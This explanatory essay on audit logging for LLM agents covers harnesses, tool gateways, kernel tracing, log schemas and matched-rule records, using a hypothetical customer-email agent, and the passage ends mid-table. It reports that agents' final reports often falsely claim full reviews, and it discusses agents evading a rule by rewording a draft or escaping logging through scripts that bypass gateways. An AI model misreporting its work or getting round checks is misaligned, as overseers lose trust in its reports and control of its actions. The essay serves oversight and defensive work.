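# Audit logs for LLM agents: recent-event buffers, matched-rule records and the contents of a trustworthy run trace

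## What happens in an agent run, and who writes the record

An LLM agent is a large language model that uses tools over several steps, inside a program that runs it. It may query a database, change files, send messages or hand part of its task to another agent. An audit log is a record that lets someone establish afterwards what the agent did, whether the rules at the time allowed it, and who was responsible. The agent's output alone is seldom enough to establish these things. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that even a correct final answer doesn't show which evidence supported it or whether the tool calls along the way were justified.

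Computer security had audit trails long before LLM agents existed, and aviation has the flight recorder, a crash-protected device that investigators read after an accident. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) borrow the name for a logging system and trace its software ancestry to tamper-evident audit logs and the log digests of cloud providers. They say agents now take the kind of consequential, disputable actions that only human operators and cloud services used to take.

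*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), an earlier proposal specific to agents, proposes three ways to get information about where, why, how and by whom agents are used: identifiers attached to an agent's outputs, real-time monitoring and activity logs. The logs are meant for tracing a harm to its source after it has happened. One drawback the paper identifies is that when an agent runs a person's errands, its log comes close to being a record of that person's activities.

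### Eight events

The hypothetical run below takes place at a company whose staff use an agent to write to customers. It is modeled on an example in *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026).

1. The run starts. The first entry states the versions of the model, the prompt and the policy (the set of rules in force).
2. A user asks the agent to email a customer.
3. The agent queries the customer's records.
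4. The agent tries to send a draft. A rule forbids account numbers in outgoing mail, and the policy check refuses the attempt.
5. The agent tries again with changed text. The check holds this attempt for approval.
6. A person approves it.
7. The email goes out.
8. The run ends.

The next day the customer complains that the email disclosed something it should not have.

The model does only some of this. A language model takes in text and puts out text. To query the records in event 3, it writes a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and its arguments. Other code reads the call, runs the query, turns the result into text and adds it to the model's next input. The model then writes its next step, and the loop repeats until the run stops.

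That other code is the harness. Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the word for all code that runs between one call to the model and the next. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, gives the formula agent = model + harness and dates the phrase "harness engineering" to February 2026. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites the documentation for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness controls, among other things, what the model sees, which tools it may call, where state is stored and when execution may stop.

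This is why event 1 has to state versions. Developers change harnesses far more often than they retrain models, and *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) warns that a harness update can fundamentally alter an agent's behaviour even when the model stays the same. Shah and Kathrotia cite a measurement in which coding harnesses around the same model differed by up to 40 times in tokens (units of text) used per solved task. An entry that names the model but omits the harness therefore identifies only part of the agent.

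Each of the eight lines is an event, one recorded occurrence in the run. Three are tool calls the model wrote: the query, the refused send, and the send that had to wait. Event 7 is the delayed execution of the call from event 5. Events 1, 2, 6 and 8 are not tool calls, so a log of only tool calls would leave out the user's request and the approval.

The transcript is the text of the run as the model saw and wrote it, including tool outputs. It may not contain event 6, because the harness may return only a confirmation that the mail was sent. The transcript can also lose content. A harness often shortens a long input by summarising older turns, and Shah and Kathrotia cite tests in which such summaries kept on average only 17% of the constraints users had set. When the harness rolls a run back to an earlier state, it also cuts turns from the stored transcript. Shah and Kathrotia therefore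 want the audit log in a separate store that the agent cannot modify.

A run trace is the ordered record of events and the links between them. For instance, it links the sending in event 7 to the approval in event 6, and that approval to the exact draft in event 5. Time order alone does not supply those links. Wang and colleagues distinguish what happened, what influenced an outcome and what evidence supports it. In this run, the customer's file could well have influenced the email without supporting anything it says.

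### Who can write the record

A record of this run can arise in five places.

| Where | Events within view | Out of view |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own account | Whatever the model mentions in its closing message | Whatever it omits or gets wrong |
| The harness | All eight, if the approval passes through it | What a program does once the harness has started it |
| A tool gateway (a checkpoint in front of the tools) | 3 to 7 | The user's request; calls that go round the gateway |
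| The operating system | Processes, files and connections, as at 3 and 7 | What any of them was for |
| The outside service | 3 for the database, 7 for the mail provider | The request, the refusal and the approval |

An agent's closing message is a poor record of its run, though people tend to read it as one. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on file-review tasks, with all the files small enough together to fit into the model's input, and compared each final report with the tool calls and their results. Even under a lenient test, which counted a file as touched if the record contained a single line found only in that file, the agent had not touched every file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs the report was misleading, because it either claimed a full review (52.8%) or did not disclose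 the gap (27.5%). These percentages may not hold for other work, such as sending email, and the figures for misleading reports depend on how another model categorized them. The researchers could catch the false reports only because they had a record that did not depend on the model's own account.

Shah and Kathrotia reach the same conclusion from a security perspective. A model may misreport what it read or why it acted, so harness code should write the entry as content passes through it. In the example, the harness handles the user's request, the model's exact wording, the refusal and the result. If it starts another program, it can't record what happens inside that program. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) warn in *AgentSight* that a single shell command is enough to escape this kind of logging, because the log shows a successful call to "execute script" but not what the script then did.

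A gateway intercepts each tool call before it runs. Nian and colleagues describe their own gateway, Aegis, which scans the call's arguments for signs of risk, applies the configured rules, and then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. Its median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which hardly matters when a model typically takes one to thirty seconds to answer. Each log entry contains the tool's name, the full arguments, the output, the time and the decision, so Aegis would record events 4 and 5 very well. It also records the immediate executor and the session, but not the whole chain of people and agents who passed the task down.

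The operating system is at a lower level still. File writes and network connections go through its kernel no matter how the agent makes them, but the kernel's log doesn't record their purpose. Zheng and colleagues say that a monitor at this level can't distinguish an agent writing a data-analysis script from a hijacked agent writing malware. Their tool tries to link kernel events to the messages between agent and model. It captures the messages in unencrypted form, records the kernel events, and matches the two by process ancestry, by shared details such as file names, and by time, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.

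In *AgentLoupe*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) show where this matching fails. If an agent writes a script and schedules it to run an hour later, the system's scheduler starts the script. Its process therefore does not descend from the agent's, and it begins after the time window has closed. The researchers label the file so that any process that later opens it inherits the label. This worked in two case studies and slowed tasks by at most 8%. They have not yet measured how often the labels miss a real link or create a false one.

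The mail provider and the database keep their own logs. Chan and colleagues note that a provider knows only what happens on its own service, while the deployer, the firm that runs the agent, can in principle access all inputs and outputs, though it may choose not to store the inputs to protect privacy. At event 7, the harness records its request to send the email and the reply it received, but only the provider records what it did with the request. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore separate, in each entry, the action the model proposed, the command that ran and the change that resulted. A provider's log is also useful in a dispute because the agent's operator usually cannot edit it.

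Event 4, the refused email, is the hardest to record independently. The email never reaches the mail provider, and the kernel shows at most a connection to the company's own gateway. Only the code that refused the email and the surrounding harness can record the refusal, and both normally belong to the company whose conduct is in question.

### Debugging traces and audit records

Widely available products such as LangSmith and Langfuse record an agent's prompts, replies and tool calls so that developers can find out why a run went wrong. Bindschaedler and colleagues observe that these tools assume that logs can change and that a single party both produces and reads them. Those assumptions are fine for debugging, because the developer can thin out or delete the trace without wronging anyone.

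An audit record is meant to let someone other than the operator check what happened, possibly someone who does not trust the operator. It needs some protection against later alteration, but that protection does not make it complete. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that their recorder guarantees the integrity of the events that reach it, but they do not guarantee that every event does, so a record could contain only genuine entries and still be missing some events.

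If the log held only events 3 and 7, the run would look clean, because the auditor would see only that the agent read the customer's records and sent an email. With events 4 and 5, the auditor would know to check whether the second draft left out the account number or spelled it in words so that the rule no longer matched. Event 6 shows that a person allowed the second draft to be sent.

Nian and colleagues distinguish accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, meaning that an auditor can determine whether the system complied with policy and can assign responsibility for violations. Auditability is the system's capacity to produce, preserve and expose enough trustworthy evidence to make this possible. Auditing is reconstructing the run and judging it from that evidence. In the example, the company settled the question of auditability when it chose what the harness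 would record, long before auditing began on the morning of the complaint.

They argue that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This holds for accountability in their sense, which is a finding based on evidence about the run, but a court might still make the company pay for the email without any log. Shah and Kathrotia likewise distinguish tracing a technical failure from allocating legal responsibility for it.

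Nian and colleagues argue that ordinary observability tools, such as dashboards and traces, are not enough for an audit. These tools show an operator that something happened, but an audit has to determine what happened, whether it complied with policy and who was responsible. A dashboard that shows every prompt and tool name is still inadequate if it omits approvals, the caller's identity, the category of data involved or any guarantee of integrity. In their comparison of existing work, observability tools do not address responsibility or the integrity of evidence at all. That finding rests on one survey of 17 tools from 2024, however, and newer products may do better. Nian and colleagues also concede that all their evidence came from their own tools and that they have not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

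Shah and Kathrotia put the matter to a test. They ran 240 multi-step trajectories, half of them with injected faults such as an approval reused after a rollback, and compared three kinds of log:

| Log | Violations found | False alarms on harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tracing spans (OpenTelemetry's format for AI systems) | 23.3% | 35.0% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% |
| Their own fuller records | 98.3% | 0% |

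Shah and Kathrotia designed both the faults and the winning format, so that format's lead is unsurprising and the size of the lead is weak evidence. The cause of the false alarms is more informative. The standard spans held no durable record of approvals, so the checks flagged privileged actions that someone had approved. A replay study by Kekatos and colleagues, which Shah and Kathrotia cite, found the same problem in existing agent logs. Those logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, and general rules applied to them flagged 29.3% of harmless runs.

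The objection is partly right. Shah and Kathrotia say that existing tracing infrastructure can carry their records as spans, so a company need not build a second logging system. But it does have to change what each entry contains and who can alter it afterwards.

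## What each event must record

An auditor can work only with the fields that someone chose to record. For event 7 of the example run, the sending of the email, a sparse log might hold this line:

```
14:06:02  send_email  ok
```

It tells the auditor that a mail tool ran shortly after two o'clock and reported no error. A full entry for the same event, with made-up values, could look like this:

```
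sequence number   7
run               run-4183
time of event     2026-09-14 14:06:02.417 UTC
time of entry     2026-09-14 14:06:02.981 UTC
written by        harness
requested by      staff-117 (event 2)
agent             customer-mail-agent
authority         may email this branch's customers
model             the provider's exact model identifier
harness version   2.8.1
prompt version    31
policy version    12
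tool              send_email, version 4
arguments         recipient, subject and body in full (draft 2)
approval          event 6, by staff-042, for draft 2
parent event      event 5
result            accepted, provider's message number 77f0c2
outside effect    message found in provider's log at 14:09 (added later)
```

The harness already has nearly all of this information when it sends the email. Only the last line takes extra work, because someone has to check another company's system.

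### What the fields answer

Each event needs a timestamp and a separate sequence number that gives its order within the run, because the clocks of two machines can disagree and two events can share a timestamp. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format for agents, also requires every record to state whether the recorder wrote it before, during or after the action. If the company records the refusal in event 4 only after the run, for example, the entry is no evidence that the refusal stopped anything. The first version of the draft, from March 2026, lacked this field, and Sharif acknowledges in the revision that a log could follow that version exactly without showing that any check came before the action. The new field is still only the recorder's own statement of when it wrote the record.

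The auditor needs to know who made the request and what permission the agent had, as well as the agent's name, because every employee at the company uses the same agent. TinyFish, an AI company, points out that the fields in OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for tracing software, identify the software that ran, but an auditor wants to know who authorized the agent and under what constraints. The chain from person to action can also be long. Nian and colleagues describe a case in which agent A passes a task to agent B, which picks a third-party skill, which calls an outside service. If the log contains only B's call, the auditor can see that B executed it but not that A started the task.

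Each event must repeat the versions stated in event 1, because a run can last for hours and someone may change the rules partway through. If the company loosened its mail rules between events 4 and 5, the second draft might get further because of the new rules, regardless of how the agent changed the text. An auditor who had only the version from event 1 would not find out. Microsoft's *AGT Audit and Compliance Specification*, part of its Agent Governance Toolkit, gives a similar reason for recording the policy version, which is to guard against a silent return to older rules. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* have separate fields for the model that the harness requested and the model that answered, which in their examples are gpt-4 and gpt-4-0613.

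The exact arguments matter most for the customer's complaint about what the email disclosed. Neither the tool's name nor a description such as "sent account update" shows what information it contained.

The result is the reply the harness received, and the effect is the change in the outside system. The "ok" in the sparse line could mean that the tool ran without error, that the mail provider accepted the message, or that the customer received it. A result can indicate success when the intended effect didn't happen, or failure when it did. If the provider's reply is lost, for example, the harness records a timeout even though the email was sent, and a retry sends it again. The provider's message number lets an auditor find the matching entry in the provider's log.

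An approval entry should record the approver, the time and the exact content approved. An entry that says only "approved: yes" doesn't show whether the person read the email draft or just clicked on a notice that an email was waiting, or whether the text changed after the click.

An event's parent is the earlier event that led to it, which is not always the event just before it. Sharif's format has a field with "parent" in its name, but that field holds the identifier of the immediately preceding record, so it shows only the order of events, not their causes. The format does link each tool's response to the call that produced it. Nian and colleagues remark that traces usually show what each step did but not what it relied on, so the auditor has to infer the dependencies.

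### Five dimensions of auditability

Nian and colleagues start from the verdict an auditor has to defend, which they divide into five parts: the action, the context in which it occurred, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence. Each part requires the record to have one property, and they assign two metrics to each property.

| Dimension | Auditor's question | Metrics |
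|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Action coverage rate: share of relevant actions that appear in the record. Record fidelity: share of the needed fields that survive for those actions |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Phase coverage: share of the run's phases that the record shows. Gap burden: total length of the phases it does not show |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Decidability rate: share of rules that the record can decide. Detection latency: time from a violation to the moment the record can reveal it |
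| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Attribution completeness: share of actions with the whole responsibility chain. Chain depth: average length of the chain recovered |
| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the evidence? | Integrity strength: four levels, from no protection to digital signatures. Verification cost: time needed to check the record |

A log can fail on one of these dimensions and do well on the rest. For example, a log with complete entries for only events 3 and 7 would describe those two actions in detail but give little of their context. The dimensions also depend on one another. A rule check can't use an action or phase that is missing from the log, and if the company can edit the log unnoticed, good scores on the other four dimensions mean little.

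A run counts as auditable for a given set of rules if its record meets thresholds that the deployer chooses. Nian and colleagues set no threshold for detection latency, chain depth or the resources needed for verification. They treat these as measures of how good an audit is or how many resources it takes, so a run can be auditable even if checking it takes a week.

They also argue that five dimensions are enough. Timeliness, for instance, falls under detection latency, and privacy limits how a company may collect evidence but isn't part of the evidence itself. They offer no formal proof, and the argument is only as strong as the five-part verdict it's based on. An auditor who also had to decide what the agent intended would need a sixth part.

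### Coverage and fidelity in the example run

The two metrics for recoverability have simple formulas. Call a step relevant if it is a tool call, outside request, file operation, database query, approval or delegation. Then

```
action coverage rate = relevant steps with at least one recorded field
                       / all relevant steps

record fidelity      = average, over the steps that appear in the record, of
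                       (needed fields recorded / needed fields)
```

Here the needed fields of a step are the smallest set from which an auditor can reconstruct its effect on the outside world.

Five of the eight events are relevant: the query, the refused attempt, the held attempt, the approval and the sending (events 3 to 7). Nian and colleagues do not prescribe a list of needed fields, so the calculation assumes that each of these events needs five: the time, who acted, the tool or type of action, the exact arguments and the result. It also assumes that the sending needs a sixth, the approval.

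A thin log has one line for each tool call that ran, so it covers events 3 and 7, and its coverage rate is 2/5, or 0.40. Each line contains the time, the tool and "ok". The "ok" doesn't count as a result, because it includes neither the customer data the query returned nor the provider's reply. Fidelity is the average of 2/5 and 2/6, about 0.37.

| Log | Action coverage rate | Record fidelity |
|---|---|---|
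| Bare lines for events 3 and 7 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Bare lines for all five relevant events | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| Full entries for all five | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The middle row shows why one number is not enough. This log records every relevant action but lacks about half of the needed fields, including the text of every email. Its fidelity is above 0.37 only because a bare "refused", "held" or "granted" states the whole result of events 4, 5 and 6.

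These figures depend on subjective scoring choices. Counting "ok" as a result would raise the thin log's fidelity from 0.37 to 0.55. The formula also gives every field the same weight, so deleting the arguments of all three send entries from the full log lowers fidelity only to about 0.89, even though it removes the text that the customer complained about. A company could therefore report a high score and still be unable to produce that text.

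Measuring lifecycle coverage requires a separate assumption about what counts as a phase. If each of the eight events is a phase, the thin log records two of them, so its phase coverage is 0.25 and its gap burden is six steps. In longer runs, logs with the same phase coverage can have very different gap burdens. Nian and colleagues describe a log with 90% phase coverage, where the missing phase could be one step long or a thousand.

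All of these metrics compare the record with what happened. An auditor who has only the log doesn't know how many relevant steps there were, and so cannot calculate the coverage rate. The metrics therefore suit tests before deployment, in which the company runs known tasks and checks what its log captured. Phase coverage also cannot distinguish an approval that never took place from one that nobody recorded, because the approval phase is missing from the log in both cases. Nian and colleagues call this an open problem and suggest explicit markers for the start and end of each phase.

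### One missing field

Nian and colleagues define three outcomes for checking a rule against a record: comply, violate or undecidable. A rule is undecidable if the record lacks a field needed to tell compliance from violation. Structural rules are rules that a machine can check from recorded fields, such as "tool X requires prior user approval". Under their Proposition 1, a structural rule is undecidable from a record if a field it needs is missing from every entry that could help decide it.

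In the published proof, a rule is decidable only if every field it needs appears somewhere in the relevant entries. One of those fields appears in none of the entries, so the rule is not decidable. This nearly restates the definition, and Nian and colleagues say the result is not deep.

Suppose two runs are identical except that a person approved the email in only one of them. If the log has no place for approvals, both runs produce identical logs, and any method of checking the log must return the same answer for both. Only the approved run complied, so a definite answer would be wrong for one of them. Logging more events of the kinds already recorded does not help, because both runs would produce those events too.

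With the thin log, the result for the rule "an email needs prior approval" is "undecidable". The log shows an email and no approval, but it would show no approval even if one had been given. Reporting a violation would be a mistake, and this mistake caused the false alarms from standard traces in Shah and Kathrotia's test.

With the full log, an auditor can tell whether the run followed the rule. Event 7 points to event 6, which comes earlier, and both refer to draft 2, so the run complied. To find a violation, the auditor would need a log that reliably records every approval and contains none for this email.

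An intermediate log might contain the line "14:05:40 approval granted" without saying what the person approved. In the example only one draft was waiting, so the auditor could work it out. With two drafts waiting, the rule would again be undecidable, even though the log has an approval entry. The proposition gives a condition that is necessary for a verdict but not sufficient.

One missing field can make several rules impossible to check. If the log omits approvals, the company also can't check "refunds need approval", "nobody may approve their own request" or "approvals expire after an hour". If four of its ten rules depend on that field, dropping it cuts the decidability rate from 1 to 0.6. Nian and colleagues point out that if a field was never recorded and left no trace elsewhere, no later analysis can recover it.

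Taken literally, the proposition is slightly too strict, because the list of needed fields has to depend on the case. For example, a rule might require prior approval for any email that contains an account number. If the log has the full text of an email and there is no account number in it, the run complied whether or not anyone approved the email. The missing approval field can't change the verdict here, so the two-run argument does not apply.

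More seriously, all of this covers only structural rules, and the customer's complaint is about a different kind of rule. A rule such as "do not disclose information that could identify the customer" depends on meaning and context, and Nian and colleagues leave such rules as an open problem. A complete record of the example run would establish that the approval was in order. It would also preserve the text for a person to judge, but would not settle the complaint by itself.

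They also give no guidance on thresholds. Nobody has shown whether a coverage rate of 0.95 is good enough for a mail agent or for one that makes payments, and they expect the answer to vary with the risk, the rules and the law. They have not yet audited a deployed system end to end, so they also have not tested whether two auditors would reach the same verdict from a record that meets any given thresholds.

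### Three schemas compared

A schema lists the fields that a log format defines and specifies which ones a log must contain. Three schemas from 2026 show what current proposals achieve.

Microsoft's specification, published as a draft of version 1.0, defines several kinds of entry. The comparison below uses the most detailed, the audit entry of its Agent Mesh component.

Sharif's format is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many internet standards. The draft is meant to address the logging requirement in the EU's AI Act. The IETF has not adopted it and lists it in its tracker as an individual submission. The current revision is from August 2026, and Internet-Drafts expire after six months.

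OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define the names and meanings of fields in spans, which are timed entries for single operations. The conventions are still in development, and OpenTelemetry has moved them to their own repository. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) dates the move to June 2026 and reports that the new repository had no official release as of August 21. The table uses the agent conventions as they stood in spring 2026.

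| Information | Microsoft | Sharif | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Required | Required, with the phase of writing | Start and end of each span |
| Agent's identity | Required | Required | Required if applicable |
| Person who made the request | No named field | No named field | No named field |
| Agent version | No named field | Required | Required if available |
| Model | No named field | Optional | Requested model required if available, answering model recommended |
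| Policy version | Optional | Optional reference to the policy or rule, no separate version | No named field |
| Tool arguments | Optional fingerprint | Fingerprint required | A field for the text exists |
| Result | Optional, "success" by default | Required | Error type required after an error |
| Approval | Optional approver | Optional | No named field |
| Parent event | No named field | Preceding record required | Link to the parent span |

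None of the three defines a field for the person who made the request. Microsoft and Sharif both allow free-form data in an entry, so a company can record the requester there. But if each company invents its own name for that field, an auditor has to learn a new one for each company's log.

None of these schemas requires enough information to check the simplest rule in this section, that an email needs prior approval. Microsoft even forbids using the presence or absence of the approver field to judge whether a log conforms. Sharif comes closest, because for systems that EU law classes as high-risk it requires the log to record the authorization decision before any action that changes outside state. That record shows that something authorized the email, though not necessarily a person.

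Microsoft's result field defaults to "success", so that is what the entry reads if a developer forgets to fill it in. An auditor then can't distinguish an action that succeeded from one whose outcome nobody recorded. An empty default would be better because it would at least make the gap visible.

The schemas take opposite approaches to privacy for tool arguments. Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs in the audit record and stores only a cryptographic fingerprint of each, a short code calculated from the text. Anyone who has the text can check it against the fingerprint, but nobody can reconstruct the text from the fingerprint. Companies that want to keep the text for debugging must store it in a separate system with its own access controls. If the mail company has deleted that copy, it can no longer use its log to answer the customer's complaint. In Nian and colleagues' terms, the action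 is covered but hard to recover.

OpenTelemetry has a field for the arguments as text. But its conventions make recording the chat history, the model's replies and the system instructions opt-in, and include a warning that messages are likely to contain personal data. They also allow the tracing code to shorten messages. A default trace of the example run might therefore lack the user's request in event 2, and a developer who turns on chat history recording may still get only part of the request.

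The field names keep changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI conventions in every version from 1.37 to 1.41. Version 1.37 replaced the field for the AI system with one for its provider, and 1.38 added details of tool calls. OpenTelemetry also says existing tracing code should not switch to the newer conventions by default. Two logs from the same month can therefore use different names for the same thing, so each entry should state its schema version. Microsoft requires a schema version field in its governance events, but not in the separate audit entry compared here.

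### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they act. That text may not explain what followed, but it might help an auditor interpret the agent's actions. In event 5, for example, the agent changed the email after the refusal. Its reasoning might state a plan to remove the account number, which would be a correction, or to disguise it, which would be an evasion.

A stated plan to evade the rule would be useful evidence of intent, because it would show that the model had put the rule and a way round it into words. The evidence would be stronger if the harness recorded the plan before the attempt and the new draft fits it. A stated plan to obey deserves less weight, because the model can easily write one and the draft may contradict it. Either way, the auditor should compare the two drafts, because the arguments of events 4 and 5 show directly whether the account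 number is still there.

Reasoning text does not prove what caused an action, because the model generates that text too. The model could have written the same email after different reasoning, and a note in the customer's file could have prompted the disclosure without being mentioned in the reasoning. The earlier finding that agents' closing reports often misstate the work is also a reason for caution, though it concerned reports written after the work, not reasoning written before an action.

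To test for a cause, an investigator must change something and see what happens. They could restore the same model, harness, prompt and tool outputs, remove the note from the file, run the step many times and count how often the disclosure still occurs. This requires the exact inputs and versions, which is another reason to record them, and a provider that still offers the model. Even then, the reruns show only a tendency and do not establish what happened in the original run.

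An auditor can check most rules without the model's reasoning. Nian and colleagues audit actions, "not every latent model state", and their verdict does not depend on intent. What the model wrote to itself does not change whether a person approved the email. Intent matters more when an investigator is deciding whether to fix a vague instruction or stop using the agent.

Sharif makes reasoning optional and stores only its fingerprint. If the company kept the text elsewhere, the fingerprint can confirm that the text it later produces is the original. Otherwise, the log shows only that some reasoning existed. The same part of the format has optional fields for the agent's confidence and the number of alternatives it considered. Sharif offers all three as support for explainability, which is too generous when the numbers come from the model. The format does not say how to measure confidence,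 though a value such as 0.92 looks like a measurement.

Sometimes the company can't record the model's full reasoning because the provider doesn't return it. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have returned only summaries for some of their models. The harness can log only what it receives, and a summary may leave out the sentence an investigator needs. Greptime lists a count of reasoning tokens among the additions in version 1.41 of the OpenTelemetry conventions, but this count measures only the length of the reasoning.

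If a company keeps the reasoning, it should go in a separate field from the record of what the agent did. The entry should label it as the model's own text and record whether it is complete, summarized by the provider or withheld by the provider. The reasoning also needs the same protection as the customer's file, since the model may have copied parts of that file into it.

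## Records of matched rules

In event 4, a policy check rejected the first draft of the email. A rule engine usually performs such checks, comparing each proposed action with a set of rules before the harness carries it out. The engine's log entry is called a matched-rule record, and it should contain enough information for an auditor to work out the reason for the decision.

### From tool call to decision

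Aegis, the gateway from the first section, works this way, and *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes how it processes a call. Client code in the harness intercepts the tool call, pauses the agent and sends the tool's name and arguments to the gateway. The gateway collects all the text in the arguments, down to 32 levels of nesting and up to 10,000 strings. If the arguments exceed either limit, it flags the call as suspicious, because an attacker could have hidden something in the part it didn't read. It then searches the text for 22 patterns in seven categories, including database attacks, attempts to read password files, and personal data. Finally, it checks the call against the company's configured policies.

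The gateway blocks calls that violate a policy, holds other calls for human review if they look risky, and allows the rest. While a call is on hold, the client checks for a decision every two seconds for up to five minutes. The record should distinguish a refusal from a timeout, because a timeout may mean that nobody looked at the request.

Several rules can match the same action, so an engine also needs an order of precedence. In Cedar, the policy language that AWS uses to control agents, a matching policy that forbids an action overrides any that permit it. Cedar also denies every action that no policy matches, and the record of such a refusal has to name this default as the reason.

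### The records for events 4 and 5

Suppose that policy version 12 has nine rules for email. Rule mail-04 forbids account numbers in outgoing mail, and mail-02 requires a person's approval for any email to a customer. A refusal outweighs a hold. With made-up values, the two records could look like this:

```
event               4
checked             2026-09-14 14:03:11.208 UTC, before execution
action              send_email, draft 1
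policy version      12
input evaluated     recipient, subject and body of draft 1, in full
rules evaluated     9 of 9, no errors
deciding rule       mail-04 (no account numbers)
part that matched   body, characters 212 to 219
other matches       mail-02 (approval for customer email)
decision            deny
enforced            yes
reply to agent      "Refused: the body contains an account number."
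retry of            none
```

```
event               5
checked             2026-09-14 14:03:29.745 UTC, before execution
action              send_email, draft 2
policy version      12
input evaluated     recipient, subject and body of draft 2, in full
rules evaluated     9 of 9, no errors
deciding rule       mail-02 (approval for customer email)
part that matched   recipient, found in customer list
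other matches       none
decision            hold
enforced            yes, until event 6
reply to agent      "Waiting for approval."
retry of            event 4
```

A record needs the policy version as well as the rule's name, because the same name can refer to different rules. In Superagent's *Runtime Guardrails*, a product that monitors coding agents, a custom rule replaces any built-in rule with the same identifier. The decision record in *Complete Audit Trail*, the documentation for the small open-source library ai-tool-guard, has no policy version, and the sample rules have names such as "deny-1". If the library numbers rules by their order, as those names suggest, adding a rule could change which one "deny-1" refers to.

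The record gives the matched part as a position in the text, so the log doesn't store a second copy of the account number. A record can also avoid copying sensitive data by describing it. When Aegis holds a sample email that contains personal data, its response lists the kinds of data it found (an email address, a social security number and a card number) without repeating the values.

Even if the agent had left out the account number, the first draft in event 4 would have needed approval under mail-02. Listing the other matches makes this clear to an auditor, who might think from mail-04 alone that the draft would have gone straight to the customer without the number.

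The decision and its enforcement need separate fields because many engines can run a rule without acting on it. Superagent's rules only record a finding by default, and a company has to turn on blocking for each rule. AWS can run active and log-only policies on the same request, but only the active ones affect the outcome. Without a separate enforcement field, an entry that reads "deny" could therefore describe an email that was sent. Microsoft also has a "warn" outcome for an action that goes ahead but someone should review.

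Classmethod's *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy* describes a developer's test from December 2025 in which the log entry for a call that the policy would have refused looked identical to the entry for one it would have allowed. AWS's current documentation says that outcomes in log-only mode appear in traces and metrics, so an investigator would need those as well as the ordinary log.

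The reply the agent received affects how to interpret its second draft. *AgentBouncer* (2026), a system that checks the system calls and network requests a tool makes, adds a notice of any denials to the tool's output, which the model then reads. The notice can help the agent understand permission errors, notice that a tool is acting maliciously and learn what to avoid next time. If the mail agent knew that the account number was the problem and then spelled it out in words, the second draft looks like an evasion. The same change would be harder to interpret if the agent had received only "permission error".

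When the engine records a refusal, it can't yet record what the agent does next. It therefore puts the link in the later record, marking event 5 as a repeat of the attempt in event 4, so nobody has to edit an earlier entry.

### Four meanings of "no match"

Many logs contain only matches. For instance, UiPath's *Monitoring guardrails* describes a trace view that lists each triggered guardrail with its type, severity, scope and the action taken, but it doesn't mention checks that found nothing. If the mail company had such a log, and an auditor found no match for mail-04 on the text that reached the customer, there would be four possible explanations.

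| What happened | How it could have happened here | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| No rule applied | The agent used a chat tool, and mail-04 covers only email | A check entry with an empty list of applicable rules |
| The engine checked the rule and found no match | The agent left the number out, or spelled it in words | An entry "mail-04: no match" |
| The checker failed, or someone had switched it off | The engine could not read the body, or an administrator had disabled mail-04 | An error entry, or an entry for the change of settings |
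| The action never passed the checker | The agent ran a script that contacted the mail provider directly | An email in the provider's log with no check to go with it |

The repair depends on the explanation. The company might need to extend a rule to another tool, improve the rule's wording, fix the engine or close a bypass. If an administrator disabled the rule, that also affects who is responsible.

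Access-control standards have separated some of these cases for years. The draft of XACML 4.0, a standard from the industry body OASIS, allows four decisions: Permit, Deny, NotApplicable and Indeterminate. NotApplicable means that no policy covers the request, and Indeterminate means that the engine couldn't decide. Axiomatics' *Authorization decisions* gives an example in which the engine needed exactly one value, received none, and returned Indeterminate with an error message to that effect. If it had returned only "no match", the result wouldn't have shown that the input was missing.

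No decision value can describe an action that never reached the engine. Yuan and colleagues state that Aegis does not defend against calls made outside the client code it instruments. AWS likewise says its gateway evaluates every agent action that goes through it. Even a complete log from either gateway would therefore omit the script in the last row.

A company must record non-matches wherever it may later rely on the fact that a rule didn't match. For the mail agent, that includes every attempt to send something, because the company will want to argue that the second draft passed the account-number rule. It also includes payments, deletions and any other action that changes something outside the agent. Changes to the checker need entries too, including every time someone disables a rule or the engine restarts. For routine reads that no rule restricts, a count of non-matches per rule may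 be enough.

These entries can be short. From "Rules evaluated: 9 of 9, no errors" and one matching rule, an auditor can conclude that the other eight did not match, provided the company has kept the text of policy version 12. An engine that stops at the first match has to record where it stopped, because it did not evaluate the remaining rules.

Writing the entries takes little time. *Governed MCP* (2026), which puts the checks on tool calls in the operating system's kernel, writes an audit record for every decision and reports 0.73 microseconds per record. That is the project's own measurement, but even a time a thousand times longer would be under a millisecond. The entries also need little storage. If an entry without the input takes 200 bytes, an agent that makes 10,000 calls a day produces 2 megabytes a day. The inputs take up more space and contain the customers' data.

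### Decision logs in established policy engines

Open Policy Agent is a general-purpose engine that other software queries to check whether a request is allowed. Its log format, described in *Decision Logs*, predates the current agent products and is in some respects better than their formats.

| Information | Open Policy Agent | Aegis | ai-tool-guard |
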